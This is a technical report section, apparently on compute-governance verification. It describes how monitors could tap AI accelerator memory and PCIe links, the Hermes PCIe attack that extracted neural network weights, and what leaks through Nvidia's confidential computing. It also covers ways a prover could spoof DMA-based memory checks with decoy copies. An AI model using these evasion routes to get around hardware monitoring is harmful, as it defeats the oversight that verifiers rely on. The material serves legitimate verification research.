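Intel's Crescent Island, now called the D270, is the clearest example of an exposed bus. *Crescent Island* (Mohan and Jiang, 2026), Intel's presentation at the Hot Chips conference in August, lists 160 gigabytes of LPDDR5X for Intel's own card and up to 480 for partner versions. Intel had already begun shipping samples to customers when it announced further details on 12 October, according to Mynavi News' *Intel、最大480GBメモリ搭載のAI推論向けGPU「D270」投入へ* (2026). Leaked photographs in Tom's Hardware's *Intel leans on LPDDR5X to dodge global HBM crisis* show the bare board, with places for twelve memory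 chips around the processor and eight more on the back.

Killian (2026) reports in *Intel GPU D-Series Turns Crescent Island Into A 1.3 PFLOPS AI Beast* that the D270's bus is 1,280 bits wide, and Mynavi News puts its bandwidth at 1.5 terabytes per second. That is less than half the H100's HBM bandwidth, but still a lot to record. All About Circuits describes an LPDDR5 analyser with 32 receivers, enough for the commands and data of one 16-bit channel. A full recording of one D270 would therefore take 80 analysers. The eight chips on the back would also need tap boards, and each tap board would raise a memory chip above the height the card's cooling was designed for.

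Qualcomm's AI200 carries even more memory, 768 gigabytes of LPDDR per card. On 17 November 2026, Qualcomm announced that selected customers could evaluate it through the cloud company Cirrascale. In the announcement, Qualcomm did not say where the memory chips sit, though 768 gigabytes would be hard to fit inside one package. Qualcomm listed confidential computing as a feature, so the data on the bus may be encrypted.

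The AI200's successor, the AI250, will be harder to tap. HotHardware's *Qualcomm Lands Meta As Major Launch Partner* reports that the AI250 will stack memory and computing circuits together in silicon, with a claimed 18 times the AI200's bandwidth. Qualcomm expects to send out samples in mid-2027.

Nvidia's Rubin CPX, the best-known GDDR design for large AI models, may never ship with exposed memory. Nvidia presented it in 2025 with 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, as a chip for processing long inputs before another accelerator generates the answer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) reported that the chip was missing from the company's presentation in March. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, told reporters that the company had not cancelled it and that the idea would return with the later Feynman generation, according to Hardwareluxx's *GTC 2026* (2026).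 Supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo has since predicted that it will launch in early 2027 with 288 gigabytes of HBM4, which sits inside the package, instead of GDDR7, as Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* (2026) reports.

### Where the wires run

Unlike these cards, Nvidia's Groq 3 keeps its working data mainly in SRAM, a fast type of memory on the same piece of silicon as the processor. Each chip has 512 megabytes of it, according to Tom's Hardware, so a model with 60 gigabytes of weights would need about 120 chips. The weights can stay in place while the activations move from chip to chip. A monitor would have to watch the links between chips, because there would be no memory bus to tap.

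LPDDR can be as inaccessible as HBM. In Apple's M-series computers, it sits on the processor's package, and its data lines do not reach the main circuit board. On Intel's D270, a technician can intercept the wires to the same family of memory. Neither product has a memory socket, so the difference in access comes from whether the wires leave the package.

A socket makes a tap much easier to install. In a server with eight D270 cards, a technician would have to remove and refit 160 soldered memory chips to tap them all. A verifier dealing with thousands of accelerators would probably want the manufacturer to add the taps before soldering the memory in place. With GDDR or LPDDR on the board, this would mean changing the board and its cooling, but not the processor or memory chips.

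## HBM: a memory bus inside the chip package

On an accelerator with HBM, the wires between processor and memory are a few millimetres long and stay inside the package. The accelerator's outer contacts include power, PCIe and NVLink, but none of the lines that carry data between the processor and memory.

Designers chose this arrangement for bandwidth and energy efficiency, not secrecy. In 2021, Micron's *Integrating and Operating HBM2E Memory* put the practical limit of a circuit board at about 384 data lines per processor. (Intel's D270 has 1,280, so the limit was not a hard one.) Once a board has no room for more lines, designers can raise bandwidth only by sending bits faster along each line, which takes circuits that use a lot of power at both ends. HBM instead uses thousands of lines at moderate speed.

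The first chip with HBM was AMD's Fiji graphics chip, which went into production in 2014, according to Greenberg (2024) in *Introduction to High Bandwidth Memory*. AMD had been working towards it since about 2008 and had built more than 15 prototypes. By August 2025, all leading accelerators for generative AI used HBM (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025, *Scaling the Memory Wall*).

### How the package is built

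An HBM stack contains DRAM dies, the thin pieces of silicon that store the data. Micron's HBM2E stacks have four or eight, and the newer HBM4 standard allows up to 16. The stack is less than a millimetre tall and has to be level with the processor beside it so that one flat cooling plate can cover both.

Signals move up and down the stack through tiny vertical connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs). The manufacturer makes them by etching holes through each die and filling the holes with metal. Only the top die does not need them. In HBM2E, each layer has about 5,000 TSVs, which carry power as well as signals.

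The base die, at the bottom of the stack, connects the DRAM dies to the processor and contains test and repair circuits. With HBM4, most suppliers are starting to make the base die with the same advanced processes used for ordinary processors, which lets customers add their own functions.

Microbumps, which are tiny beads of solder, cover the underside of the base die. Micron's HBM2E has 6,303 of them on a stack measuring 11 by 10 millimetres. They are about 55 micrometres apart, roughly the width of a human hair.

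The microbumps join the stack to the silicon interposer, which lies under both the stack and the processor. Manufacturers can make much finer wires in silicon than on a circuit board. Patel and colleagues count over 1,000 wires between the processor and each stack of HBM3E, a density they say neither a circuit board nor a package substrate can achieve. The processor has a matching grid of microbumps along its edge, so the wires can run straight across, side by side and equal in length.

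Some packages replace the full silicon interposer with silicon bridges, small pieces of silicon that sit only where two dies meet. SemiAnalysis reports that Google is expected to use Intel's version, EMIB-T, in its ninth-generation TPU. Bridges use less silicon but are no easier to tap, because their wires still run underneath the dies.

The last layer is the package substrate, a small board of organic material. Its solder balls connect the package to the circuit board below. PCIe, NVLink and power all pass through the substrate.

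### One read request, there and back

According to Nvidia (2022), the H100 has ten memory controllers, or two for each of its five stacks. When the H100 needs part of a model's weights that is not in its 50-megabyte cache, one of these controllers works out where the data is: the channel of the stack, the bank (a block of memory cells) within that channel, and the row and column within the bank.

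The controller then sends an ACTIVATE command with the bank and row. The command leaves the processor through its microbumps, crosses the silicon interposer, enters the base die and travels up the TSVs to the DRAM die that holds the bank. That die opens the row, which in Micron's HBM2E makes one kilobyte of data ready to read.

After a short wait, the controller sends a READ command with the column to read. The DRAM die sends 256 bits back down the stack and across the silicon interposer, in four transfers on 64 data lines. A timing signal called a strobe travels with the data and marks when the processor should sample the lines. At HBM2E's 3.2 gigabits per second, the four transfers take 1.25 nanoseconds. The controller can then read more of the open row or close it with a PRECHARGE command.

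Each of these reads returns only 32 bytes, so one pass through the 60 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example would take nearly two billion reads. Micron says all memory traffic stays inside the package. The silicon interposer carries the interface signals to the processor, so none of that traffic passes through the package substrate. Only the stack's power and ground lines continue down to the solder balls.

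Synopsys' *Ensuring Testability of an Ultra Large Scale HBM-Based Multi-Die SoC* describes a processor from the Japanese company Socionext with four HBM stacks, each joined to the processor by 1,700 signal connections. Production test equipment could not reach any of these 6,800 connections. The package has only 4,040 solder balls, some of which must carry power and other signals, so Socionext could not have brought every memory signal out of the package.

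Nvidia relies on this separation enough to leave the H100's HBM unencrypted, even in confidential computing mode.

### DDR5 and HBM compared

The table compares the connection to a DDR5 server module with the connection to an HBM stack. The contact spacing is for HBM2E, and the speed per line is for the HBM3 in an H100.

| | DDR5 module | HBM stack |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Plug-in slot | Solder microbumps inside the package |
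| Contact spacing | Just under 1 mm | About 0.055 mm |
| Wire length | Typically several centimetres or more | A few millimetres |
| Data lines | 64 | 1,024 |
| Speed per line | 5.6 gigabits per second | 5.2 gigabits per second |
| Energy to move one bit | Roughly 1.4 picojoules | About 0.3 picojoules |

Each of the H100's HBM lines runs at almost the same speed as a DDR5 data line, so a commercial logic analyser that can follow a DDR5 line could be fast enough to follow an HBM line. The difficulty is reaching the HBM lines and copying so many at once.

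The energy figures are less certain than the others. *A 4-nm 1.15 TB/s HBM3 Interface With Resistor-Tuned Offset Calibration* reports 0.29 picojoules per bit for its interface circuits. The DDR5 figure is a rough estimate of the energy lost in termination, the resistance that absorbs the signal at the end of a line so it doesn't bounce back. A terminated DDR5 line draws current whenever it is low. If the driver and termination add up to about 80 ohms on a 1.1-volt supply, the line uses about 15 milliwatts when low. If it is low half the time, it uses 1.35 picojoules per bit at 5.6 gigabits per second. Neither figure includes the energy the DRAM uses to retrieve the data.

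At the H100's full memory bandwidth, 0.29 picojoules per bit comes to about 8 watts, while the DDR5 estimate would come to about 36 watts.

### Why a probe would disturb the signal

HBM saves energy partly by leaving out termination. Micron explains that the signal doesn't need it because the fine wires weaken the signal so much. The driver at each end can also be fairly weak, because it only has to charge a short wire and a few small contacts, and a probe would add to that load.

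A formula in JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015), an early version of the industry standard, shows the effect. The time t that a signal takes to rise depends on the total capacitance C, the voltage change ΔV and the driver's current I:

t = C × ΔV / I

The standard uses a total capacitance of 2.4 picofarads and measures the rise over 0.48 volts. With a mid-range driver current of 12 milliamps, the signal takes 96 picoseconds to rise. A probe that adds 1 picofarad increases the rise time to 136 picoseconds.

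At that standard's 2 gigabits per second, each bit lasted 500 picoseconds, and an extra 40 picoseconds might have been tolerable. On the H100, a bit lasts about 190 picoseconds, so the same 40 would take up about a fifth of it. The H100's drivers and voltages differ from those of 2015, so the formula only illustrates the problem.

Newer versions of HBM also use lower signal voltages. Synopsys' *What Designers Need to Know About HBM3* says that HBM3 reduced the signal voltage from 1.2 volts to 0.4. A line charges faster when its voltage changes less, but a smaller disturbance is then enough to corrupt the signal.

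Slowing a single line can cause errors because HBM data lines are timed in groups. In HBM2E, 32 data lines share one strobe for each direction, and the wires have equal lengths so that all the bits arrive together. A probe on one line would delay its bits but not the strobe, so the processor might sample the previous bit.

An HBM package has no room inside for the resistors that a DDR5 tap board uses to limit load. The smallest standard surface-mount resistors are about a quarter of a millimetre long, more than four times the microbump spacing.

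Routing the signals out to the circuit board and back would be worse. At the H100's speed, as with DDR5, a few centimetres of extra wire would delay a signal by about the duration of one bit. The longer wires would also need termination and stronger drivers, which HBM lacks. HBM2E was designed to need much less of the training that lets a DDR5 controller adapt to a longer path. Newer generations do more of this training, but their designers have little reason to allow for centimetres of extra wire.

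Operators would be wary of any device that made memory errors more likely. Patel and colleagues report that HBM faults are already the leading cause of GPU failures in large data centres.

### Why a tap board has nowhere to go

An adapter like those for soldered graphics memory would have to fit between the HBM stack and the silicon interposer. It would need thousands of contacts on each face at the same 55-micrometre spacing. It would also lift the stack above the processor, so the cooling plate would no longer lie flat.

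The technician would first have to remove the stack without damaging anything. Micron says manufacturers cannot replace a faulty part on a silicon interposer as they can on a circuit board. Without built-in repair features, manufacturers would have to scrap the whole package over one bad solder joint, including the processor and every HBM stack.

Patel and colleagues report that, despite export controls on HBM, some buyers in China obtain it by desoldering it from GPU packages. This suggests that a stack can survive removal. But these buyers don't need the original package to keep working, whereas someone installing a tap would have to reassemble it into a working accelerator.

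A technician also cannot clip onto the wires between the stack and the processor. The stacks have to sit right next to the processor, and the wires run through the silicon interposer beneath them. To add a connection point for a tap, a manufacturer would have to add branches to the interposer, make room for more contacts on the substrate and assemble a new package. Baker and colleagues therefore judged tapping at this level very difficult.

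SPHBM4, a coming variant, will not use a silicon interposer. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*, by an executive at the chip-connection company Eliyan, says SPHBM4 is expected to use 512 data lines instead of HBM4's 2,048 and run each one four times as fast. The wires can then be longer and farther apart, and run through an ordinary organic substrate. They still stay inside the package, so SPHBM4 does not by itself expose the bus.

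### The size of a full copy

Even with a way to reach the bus, a tap would have to carry a great deal of data away. Nvidia's datasheet gives the H100 SXM, the version for large AI servers, a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. It has five HBM3 stacks with 1,024 data lines each:

5 × 1,024 = 5,120 data lines

3.35 terabytes per second × 8 = 26.8 terabits per second

26.8 terabits per second ÷ 5,120 = 5.2 gigabits per second on each line

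A fast optical link in a modern data centre carries 800 gigabits per second. Copying all of an H100's memory traffic at its peak would fill 33.5 of these links, so a tap would need 34. A server with eight H100s would need 268. Nvidia describes the H100 as well suited to network adapters that run at 400 gigabits per second, and copying the traffic from one H100 would need the bandwidth of 67 such adapters.

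These numbers cover only the data lines, and the data alone would be hard to interpret. To save power, HBM can invert a byte before sending it if more than four of its eight bits would otherwise change. It signals each inversion to the receiver on an extra line. A monitor that did not copy that line would record some bytes with every 1 and 0 swapped.

HBM also has spare lines. If a connection is faulty, the manufacturer can shift its data to the neighbouring line, that line's data to the next, and so on until the last line's data moves to the spare. Two accelerators of the same model can therefore carry the same bit on different wires, so a monitor would need to know which repairs were made to each accelerator.

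The monitor would also have to track the open rows in every channel. Siemens (2026) lists 16 independent channels for each HBM3E stack. HBM3 has the same number per stack, so an H100, with five stacks, has 80.

Copying only commands and addresses would take much less bandwidth. The H100 also comes in a PCIe version with five stacks of HBM2E and about 2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Micron's HBM2E has 16 command and address lines in each of its eight channels, so five such stacks would have 640. At about 3.1 gigabits per second each, these lines would carry about 2 terabits per second. That would fit on three 800-gigabit links, while the data would need 20.

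HBM4 widens the gap. Electronic Design gives each stack 2,048 data lines at 8 gigabits per second, or about 2 terabytes per second. An accelerator with eight stacks would have:

8 × 2,048 = 16,384 data lines

16,384 × 8 gigabits per second = 131 terabits per second

A full copy would need 164 links. Tom's Hardware reports that the next version, HBM4E, will raise the speed to 12 gigabits per second per line. A full copy from the same eight stacks would then need 246 links.

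The next table shows how the memory compares with the other connections that a monitor might watch.

| Connection | Peak bandwidth | 800-gigabit links for a full copy |
|---|---|---|
| HBM4, eight stacks | 16.4 terabytes per second | 164 |
| HBM3, H100 SXM | 3.35 terabytes per second | 34 |
| NVLink, H100 SXM | 900 gigabytes per second | 9 |
| PCIe Gen 5, H100 SXM | 128 gigabytes per second | 2 |
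| DDR5, one module at 5,600 million transfers per second | 44.8 gigabytes per second | 1 |

The NVLink and PCIe figures include both directions, so each link carries half its total one way, which is 450 gigabytes per second for NVLink and 64 for PCIe. HBM uses the same data lines for reads and writes and can use its full bandwidth for either.

A monitor could count or fingerprint the traffic instead of exporting a full copy, but it would still need circuits inside the package, next to the bus.

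### What a laboratory can reach

Memory makers can observe an HBM interface when they test their products, and failure analysts can do so when they take packages apart. Their methods get closer to the bus than an external tap could, but none of them is a good substitute for one.

#### The IEEE 1500 test port

Cadence's *Testing and Training HBM (High Bandwidth Memory) DRAM Using IEEE 1500* (2024) notes that placing HBM in the same package as the processor makes the memory harder to test. HBM therefore has a built-in test port that follows the IEEE 1500 standard. Engineers can use this port to check each connection to the processor, test the memory cells and replace faulty ones with spares.

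During a test through the port, an HBM2E stack can compress the data it receives into a short signature, similar to a hash, which engineers can compare with the signature they expect. A verifier could use a function like this, but the test uses made-up data that exercises the interface without reaching the memory cells. The 2015 JEDEC standard also lets engineers read back the last bits that arrived at the data inputs, but only in a test mode and for a single clock cycle.

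Every stack has the port, and using it does not harm the accelerator, so in that sense the method scales. However, the port does not show live traffic, and its controller is on the processor die, so a verifier would be relying on the chip it does not trust. The port's most useful information is probably the stack's unique serial number, which might help inspectors track individual accelerators.

#### The direct access port

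HBM has a second test interface called direct access. Loranger and Moon (2016) count 176 microbumps for it on an HBM2 stack. Unlike the main data lines, these connections can lead out of the package. Synopsys says that on Socionext's chip, the memory supplier could use them to test and diagnose the memory cells even after assembly.

This port gives the supplier its own way into the memory, separate from the processor's. It doesn't provide a copy of what the processor and memory are sending each other. In principle, someone might be able to pause an accelerator and read a snapshot of its memory through the port, leaving the chip intact. That would depend on how the memory supplier designed the port, and on whether the accelerator's maker connected it to the outside and left it enabled. A maker that sells confidential computing has a good reason to disable the port, since it could let an operator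 read a customer's data.

#### Bare stacks and special packages

Before assembly, the microbumps are exposed and test engineers can touch them with probes. The goal in a presentation at SWTest (2017), a chip-testing conference, was to contact about 4,000 microbumps on an HBM2 stack and test all eight channels at more than 2.4 gigabits per second. FormFactor (2017), which makes probes for such tests, reported measurements above 2 gigabits per second on the direct access channels.

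The tests show that probing is possible despite the tiny contacts and high speeds. However, the tester takes the place of the processor, so the traffic is test patterns rather than a real workload. Once the stack is soldered down, its microbumps are out of reach, and probing is difficult even before that. Socionext had 1,700 microbumps to test for each stack on the processor side, and Synopsys says there were too many of them, too close together, to probe.

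Manufacturers also build packages for testing. Synopsys' *World's First HBM4 IP Test Chip* describes a chip that Synopsys connected to real HBM to check that the two worked together. A manufacturer could build a test package in which some memory lines branch off to outer contacts. Engineers could then observe live traffic on those lines, perhaps at full speed if the branches were designed well, and the package would keep working afterwards.

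A special package would help researchers learn what memory traffic different AI workloads produce. It would not reveal what a prover's existing accelerators are doing, because nobody could add the branches to them later. A verifier who wanted these packages throughout a data centre would need a new product.

#### Opening the package

TechInsights, a chip-analysis company, removed a Micron HBM3E stack from the B300, one of Nvidia's newer accelerators. *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes how the company X-rayed the stack, cut it open, stripped it layer by layer and examined it with an electron microscope. These methods reveal how the memory is built, including its 12 DRAM dies, but not the traffic it carried. All of them except the X-ray are destructive.

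Probing a package while it runs is far more difficult. To study live chips, failure analysts can use a focused ion beam to cut down to a buried wire and attach a contact, or an infrared laser to detect switching transistors through the back of a die. Both methods usually cover only one or a few points at a time, and the H100 has 5,120 data lines. Laser measurements also typically combine many repetitions of the same test, which would not work for a workload that keeps changing.

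The H100 SXM can draw up to 700 watts, and its cooling plate covers the dies that an analyst would want to reach. Running the chip more slowly would reduce the heat and make the signals easier to record. Micron says its HBM2E works at any clock frequency from 50 megahertz to 1.6 gigahertz, although the accelerator's controller may not allow the lowest speeds. A laboratory might accept running at one thirty-second of the maximum speed, but this would be too slow for a working data centre.

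An analyst with enough time and money might therefore record some live traffic from an opened package. Preparing each chip would put it at serious risk and take skilled work on expensive equipment. The method could not scale to thousands of accelerators, and it would be of little use on a few, because the prover would know which ones the analyst had opened.

There is no well-known public example of anyone recording the HBM bus of a running accelerator. The published work on probes involves bare stacks, and TechInsights' analysis shows only structure. A recording could still exist in a specialist paper or a company laboratory, and an intelligence agency that had made one would probably not publish it. But anyone relying on such a method for verification would first have to show that it works on one chip.

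## PCIe: watching the link and reading memory through it

A verifier who cannot reach the HBM bus can still reach PCIe, because the PCIe wires leave the package and cross the circuit board. A tap on PCIe can copy what the accelerator and the rest of the server send each other. A device on the link can also request the contents of the HBM.

### What crosses the link

An accelerator depends on the host processor to load its programs, supply its data and start its work, and nearly all of this passes over PCIe. The host sends the machine code for each kernel and, when it loads a model, all of the weights. It then sends the inputs, such as a user's question, and a stream of commands. A command to launch a kernel contains the address of the kernel's code in the accelerator's memory, the addresses of its inputs and outputs, and settings such as the size of a filter. The results return over the same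 link, along with signals that a task has finished.

Most of the traffic between the processor and HBM has no counterpart on PCIe. Once the weights are in HBM, the accelerator reads them from there repeatedly. Activations stay in HBM or the caches as they pass from one layer to the next. In training, the gradients and changing weights also stay there until the host asks for a copy to save. When the accelerator copies data within HBM, only the command crosses PCIe. The main exception is a workload too big for the HBM, which has to keep moving data to and from the host's memory.

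PCIe sends data in packets. To fetch data from the host, the accelerator sends a read request with an address and a tag, and the host replies with one or more packets that carry the same tag and up to 512 bytes of data each. As with DDR5, the format is an industry standard, and test-equipment companies sell analysers that record the traffic. For an ordinary graphics card, the analyser's adapter fits between the card and its slot. Accelerators like the H100 SXM sit on a shared board, so a verifier would have to put the tap at the connectors that join this board to the rest of the server, or have the manufacturer build it in.

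### The Hermes attack

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues used a PCIe analyser to copy entire neural networks from Nvidia graphics cards (*Hermes Attack*, 2020, presented at USENIX Security 2021). They considered a company that sells a device containing its private model, such as a surveillance system. The customer has the device on site and can attach an analyser between the host and the GPU, even if both are well protected.

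Recording the traffic was easier than interpreting it. Nvidia does not publish the format of its GPU commands, and the packets do not indicate what type of layer the GPU is computing. On one card, the analyser also captured more than a million data packets while a small network classified a single image, but only about 20,000 were useful.

Zhu and colleagues first practised on networks they already knew. They repeatedly copied made-up data to the GPU until they could recognise a copy command in the recorded traffic, then did the same for launch commands. They used Nvidia's profiling tool to match kernels to types of layer. Most software uses Nvidia's standard kernels, so a kernel's machine code usually identifies the type of layer. They also noted where the settings appeared in each launch command, which varied from card to card. For example, the size of a convolution filter was in words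 102 and 103 on one card and in words 96 and 97 on another.

For the attack itself, the researchers recorded the PCIe traffic of an unfamiliar network as it classified one image. PCIe replies can arrive out of order, so they used the packets' tags to restore the order of the requests. They then matched addresses to trace the flow of data between kernels, much as DeepSniffer did.

To find the weights, they worked backwards. A launch command gave the address of a kernel's weights, but this often pointed to a copy that the GPU had made within its own memory. They looked for the command that made the copy, and then for the earlier transfer that brought the original from the host. Commands for very large transfers did not give a size, so they calculated it from the layer's dimensions. For a convolution layer, where channels are the separate sets of features that go in and come out:

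number of weights = filter width × filter height × input channels × output channels

A layer with 3-by-3 filters, 64 input channels and 128 output channels therefore has 73,728 weights.

The table shows the results on three graphics cards, the GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti. The accuracy figures come from 10,000 test images per network.

| Network | Layers | Parameters (mostly weights) | Accuracy of original | Accuracy of copy | Time to reconstruct |
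|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit classifier | 8 | 544,522 | 98.25% | 98.25% | 5 to 11 minutes |
| VGG16 | 60 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 93.59% | 11 to 17 minutes |
| ResNet20 | 72 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 91.45% | 6 to 10 minutes |

The copies Hermes produced lacked only the dropout layers, which do nothing after training. Unlike DeepSniffer, Hermes recovered the weights, because the host sent them unencrypted over PCIe while the analyser was recording. An analyser attached after the model had loaded would have missed them.

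The networks were tiny by today's standards, but even a version of VGG16 of about 500 megabytes produced slightly more traffic than the analyser could hold. It had 8 gigabytes of memory, half for each direction. Zhu and colleagues suggested using a more expensive analyser with 64 gigabytes, or making several partial recordings. A permanent monitor could avoid the problem by hashing the weights as they pass instead of storing them. The verifier could then compare the hash with the declared model's.

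A prover trying to hide its activity would be harder to monitor. It could write its own kernels, which would not match any in the verifier's records. It could also load a forbidden model in encrypted form and decrypt it inside the accelerator. The tap would still capture the kernel that did the decrypting, but someone would have to analyze its machine code to work out its purpose.

### A 70-gigabyte model on one accelerator

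A language model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, so it fits in a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of HBM. Loading it over PCIe takes at least 1.1 seconds, and a tap that recorded all of this traffic would capture the whole model.

A user then asks a question, and the model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model uses all its weights for each token, the accelerator has to read about 70 gigabytes from HBM each time, which takes about 21 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second.

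PCIe carries far less data than HBM. A token is an entry number in the model's vocabulary and fits in 4 bytes. The launch commands take more space. Zhu and colleagues recorded about 1,000 of them for the 72-layer ResNet20, and some of the settings they wanted were more than 600 bytes into a command. If each token needs 1,000 commands of 1 kilobyte, PCIe carries about 1 megabyte per token, or 1/70,000 of the HBM traffic.

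| Step | Over PCIe | Between processor and HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the model | 70 gigabytes | 70 gigabytes written |
| Generating one token | About 1 megabyte | About 70 gigabytes read |
| Generating 1,000 tokens | About 1 gigabyte | About 70 terabytes read |

The exact ratio depends on the software. Nvidia's tools can record a long sequence of kernels and launch it with one command, which shrinks the PCIe traffic further. If the host chooses each token, the accelerator must send it a score for every token in the vocabulary, which is about half a megabyte for 128,000 tokens. HBM traffic per token falls when a model uses only part of its weights for each token, or when an accelerator serves many users at once and produces a token for each of them from one pass through the weights. In all of these cases, HBM traffic is still far larger than PCIe traffic.

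The volume of PCIe traffic is therefore a poor guide to how much work an accelerator is doing. A training set of a billion tokens takes up 4 gigabytes, which can cross PCIe in about a sixteenth of a second. Training a small set of added weights for the 70-gigabyte model on this data could keep the accelerator busy for days. The launch commands would reveal more, because training uses some kernels that inference does not. But a skilled prover could put much of the job into one long-running kernel that needs few further commands.

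### Nvidia's confidential computing boundary

Hermes worked on unencrypted traffic. Encryption was the obvious defence, but Zhu and colleagues noted that ordinary GPUs had no hardware for it. Nvidia added this hardware with the H100 generation, as part of its confidential computing mode.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) describes Nvidia's threat model. Nvidia assumes that an attacker may control the host and may record or alter anything on PCIe. It does not try to stop someone who opens the package and probes the connection between the processor and HBM, because it considers this highly impractical. The system therefore encrypts sensitive data sent over PCIe, keeps it in plaintext in HBM, and uses access controls such as a firewall to keep other devices out.

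The customer's software runs in a protected virtual machine on the host. The virtual machine first agrees on secret keys with the GPU. To send data, it encrypts the data and leaves it in a staging buffer, an ordinary area of host memory that both sides can reach. The GPU fetches the encrypted data over PCIe and decrypts it into a protected region that can cover about 90% of its memory. The GPU encrypts results and returns them the same way.

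A tap on PCIe would record the weights only as ciphertext. The dictionary method from TEE.fail would not help, because a counter changes with every transfer and makes the same data look different each time. For the same reason, a verifier could not hash the encrypted weights and compare them with a known model. (TEE.fail undermined Nvidia's attestation, not this encryption.)

#### What a tap can still see

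The researchers published a further analysis at the MLSys conference in 2026. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, looked for unprotected information on six routes between the host and an H100:

| Route | What it is for | What remained exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Management calls | The driver's requests to the GPU's control processor | Most of the information around each call, but not its contents |
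| Control-processor transfers | Moving data to and from protected GPU memory for the driver | Timing that hints at the size of large transfers |
| Memory faults | Reporting invalid memory accesses | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
| Unified memory | Giving the host and GPU one set of addresses | Some queue entries and completion signals |
| Memory clearing | Erasing data before other software can use the space | The commands themselves and the completion signals |
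| CUDA | Loading models and running kernels | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The management calls reveal the most about what the driver is doing. Gu and colleagues intercepted them and labelled them using codes for 1,588 command types they had extracted from Nvidia's development kit. The GPU and driver encrypt the contents of each call, but an observer can still see when it starts and finishes. An attacker who controls the host can also change the unprotected pointers to repeat, reorder or drop calls.

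Timing reveals less, since among 4,394 transfers through the control processor, those of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer.

The memory-clearing commands could be useful to a verifier. The driver signs them so that nobody can alter them, but does not encrypt them. An observer can therefore tell when the driver orders the GPU to erase part of its memory, though not what was there before.

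Most of a model's traffic uses the CUDA route, which Gu and colleagues could not inspect. They reason that Nvidia must encrypt the weights, kernel code and launch settings on this route, but present this as speculation.

They also worked without a tap, modifying Nvidia's drivers to log what passed through them and examining the memory that the host and GPU share. The GPU reaches this memory over PCIe, so a tap should pick up much of the same information. It could also count and time the encrypted packets. With the 70-gigabyte model, it would detect a large transfer at the start and then small bursts as the accelerator produced tokens, but it could not identify the model.

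A prover who accepts monitoring could leave confidential computing off. The tap could then hash the plaintext while the data stays with the prover, as Cankaya proposes for network traffic. But the prover would lose its protection against anyone else who attached a device to the link.

### Reading HBM on request

A tap on PCIe can capture data only as it crosses the link, but a device that reads HBM by DMA can request specific data, including weights loaded hours earlier and activations that would otherwise never leave the accelerator.

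Petrie and Aarne suggest several places for such a device. Each tray in Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 linked accelerators, has eight PCIe slots for storage drives, and some may be free. A verifier could also replace the network card, which already reads HBM by DMA to send data to other servers. Another candidate is the server's management module, which controls functions such as start-up and power. It plugs in through PCIe and is easy to replace, but it is not on the main data path.

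To read the memory, the device sends a request over PCIe to an address assigned to the accelerator. The request may pass through a switch or the host processor. The accelerator translates the address into a location in HBM, a memory controller fetches the data, and the reply returns over PCIe. The device needs to know beforehand which addresses to use, and on Nvidia's accelerators a driver running on the host normally supplies them.

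Reading all 80 gigabytes this way would take at least 1.25 seconds. The HBM can transfer more than 4 terabytes in that time, so a busy accelerator could change much of its memory during the read. The copy would mix older and newer data unless the accelerator paused. A device could read a single megabyte in about 16 microseconds, so small samples are more practical.

#### Why the answer could be false

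A DMA read relies on the prover's own switch, host, driver and accelerator, so a sophisticated prover may be able to spoof it, as Petrie and Aarne warn.

Suppose the prover has declared the 70-gigabyte model but is running a forbidden one. It could keep a copy of the declared model in the host's memory, which in a large AI server is often bigger than the HBM of all its accelerators combined. When the verifier's device requests part of the declared model, an altered switch or driver could redirect the request to this copy, and the device would receive the correct bytes from host memory instead of HBM.

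Timing the reads would not reliably reveal the trick, because the device reaches both the HBM and the host's memory over PCIe, and small reads from either take roughly the same time.

Confidential computing prevents such reads because its firewall blocks access to the protected region of HBM. The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status. When Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million register positions on an H100 with confidential computing on, only 1,042 returned anything other than zero or an error, compared with about 8% when it was off.

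Petrie and Aarne think Nvidia may eventually have to let other devices through its protection so that confidential workloads can run efficiently across several servers. A verifier's device might get access the same way. Until then, a prover has to choose between Nvidia's protection and a monitor that reads HBM.

### Pings and wipes

Verifiers can try to make false answers harder to give by asking at unpredictable times. Cankaya calls one such method memory pinging and lists it as an optional addition to network taps. In its simplest form, a device requests the contents of a few random memory locations, or a hash of them. An auditor can later check the answers by re-running the declared work, as with recorded network traffic.

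A few pings can cover a lot of memory if the answers are genuine. If the prover has replaced 10% of the declared contents with something else, each random ping has a 10% chance of landing on the replaced part. The chance that n pings find it is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

With 44 pings, the chance is about 99%. But the calculation fails if the prover answers from a copy. Pings also show only what is in memory when they arrive. An accelerator could read the same weights a thousand times between two pings, or not at all, and the contents would be the same.

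A memory wipe leaves no room for hidden contents. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the accelerator's memory, then asks for a hash of that data combined with a newly chosen number. Random data cannot be compressed, so an accelerator that kept a hidden model would not have room for all the data. If the verifier sent only a short recipe for generating the data, the accelerator could store that instead and regenerate the data when needed, so the verifier has to send the data in full. Security researchers have used the same principle to clear malicious software from small devices.

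Cankaya includes wipes among the defences against evasion and leaks, and cites a first test by the engineering firm Amodo Design. At PCIe's peak speed, a wipe that fills an H100's memory takes 1.25 seconds, and reloading the 70-gigabyte model takes another 1.1. At that speed, doing both once an hour would use less than 0.1% of the accelerator's time. In practice it would take longer, because real transfers are slower and the accelerator also has to compute the hash.

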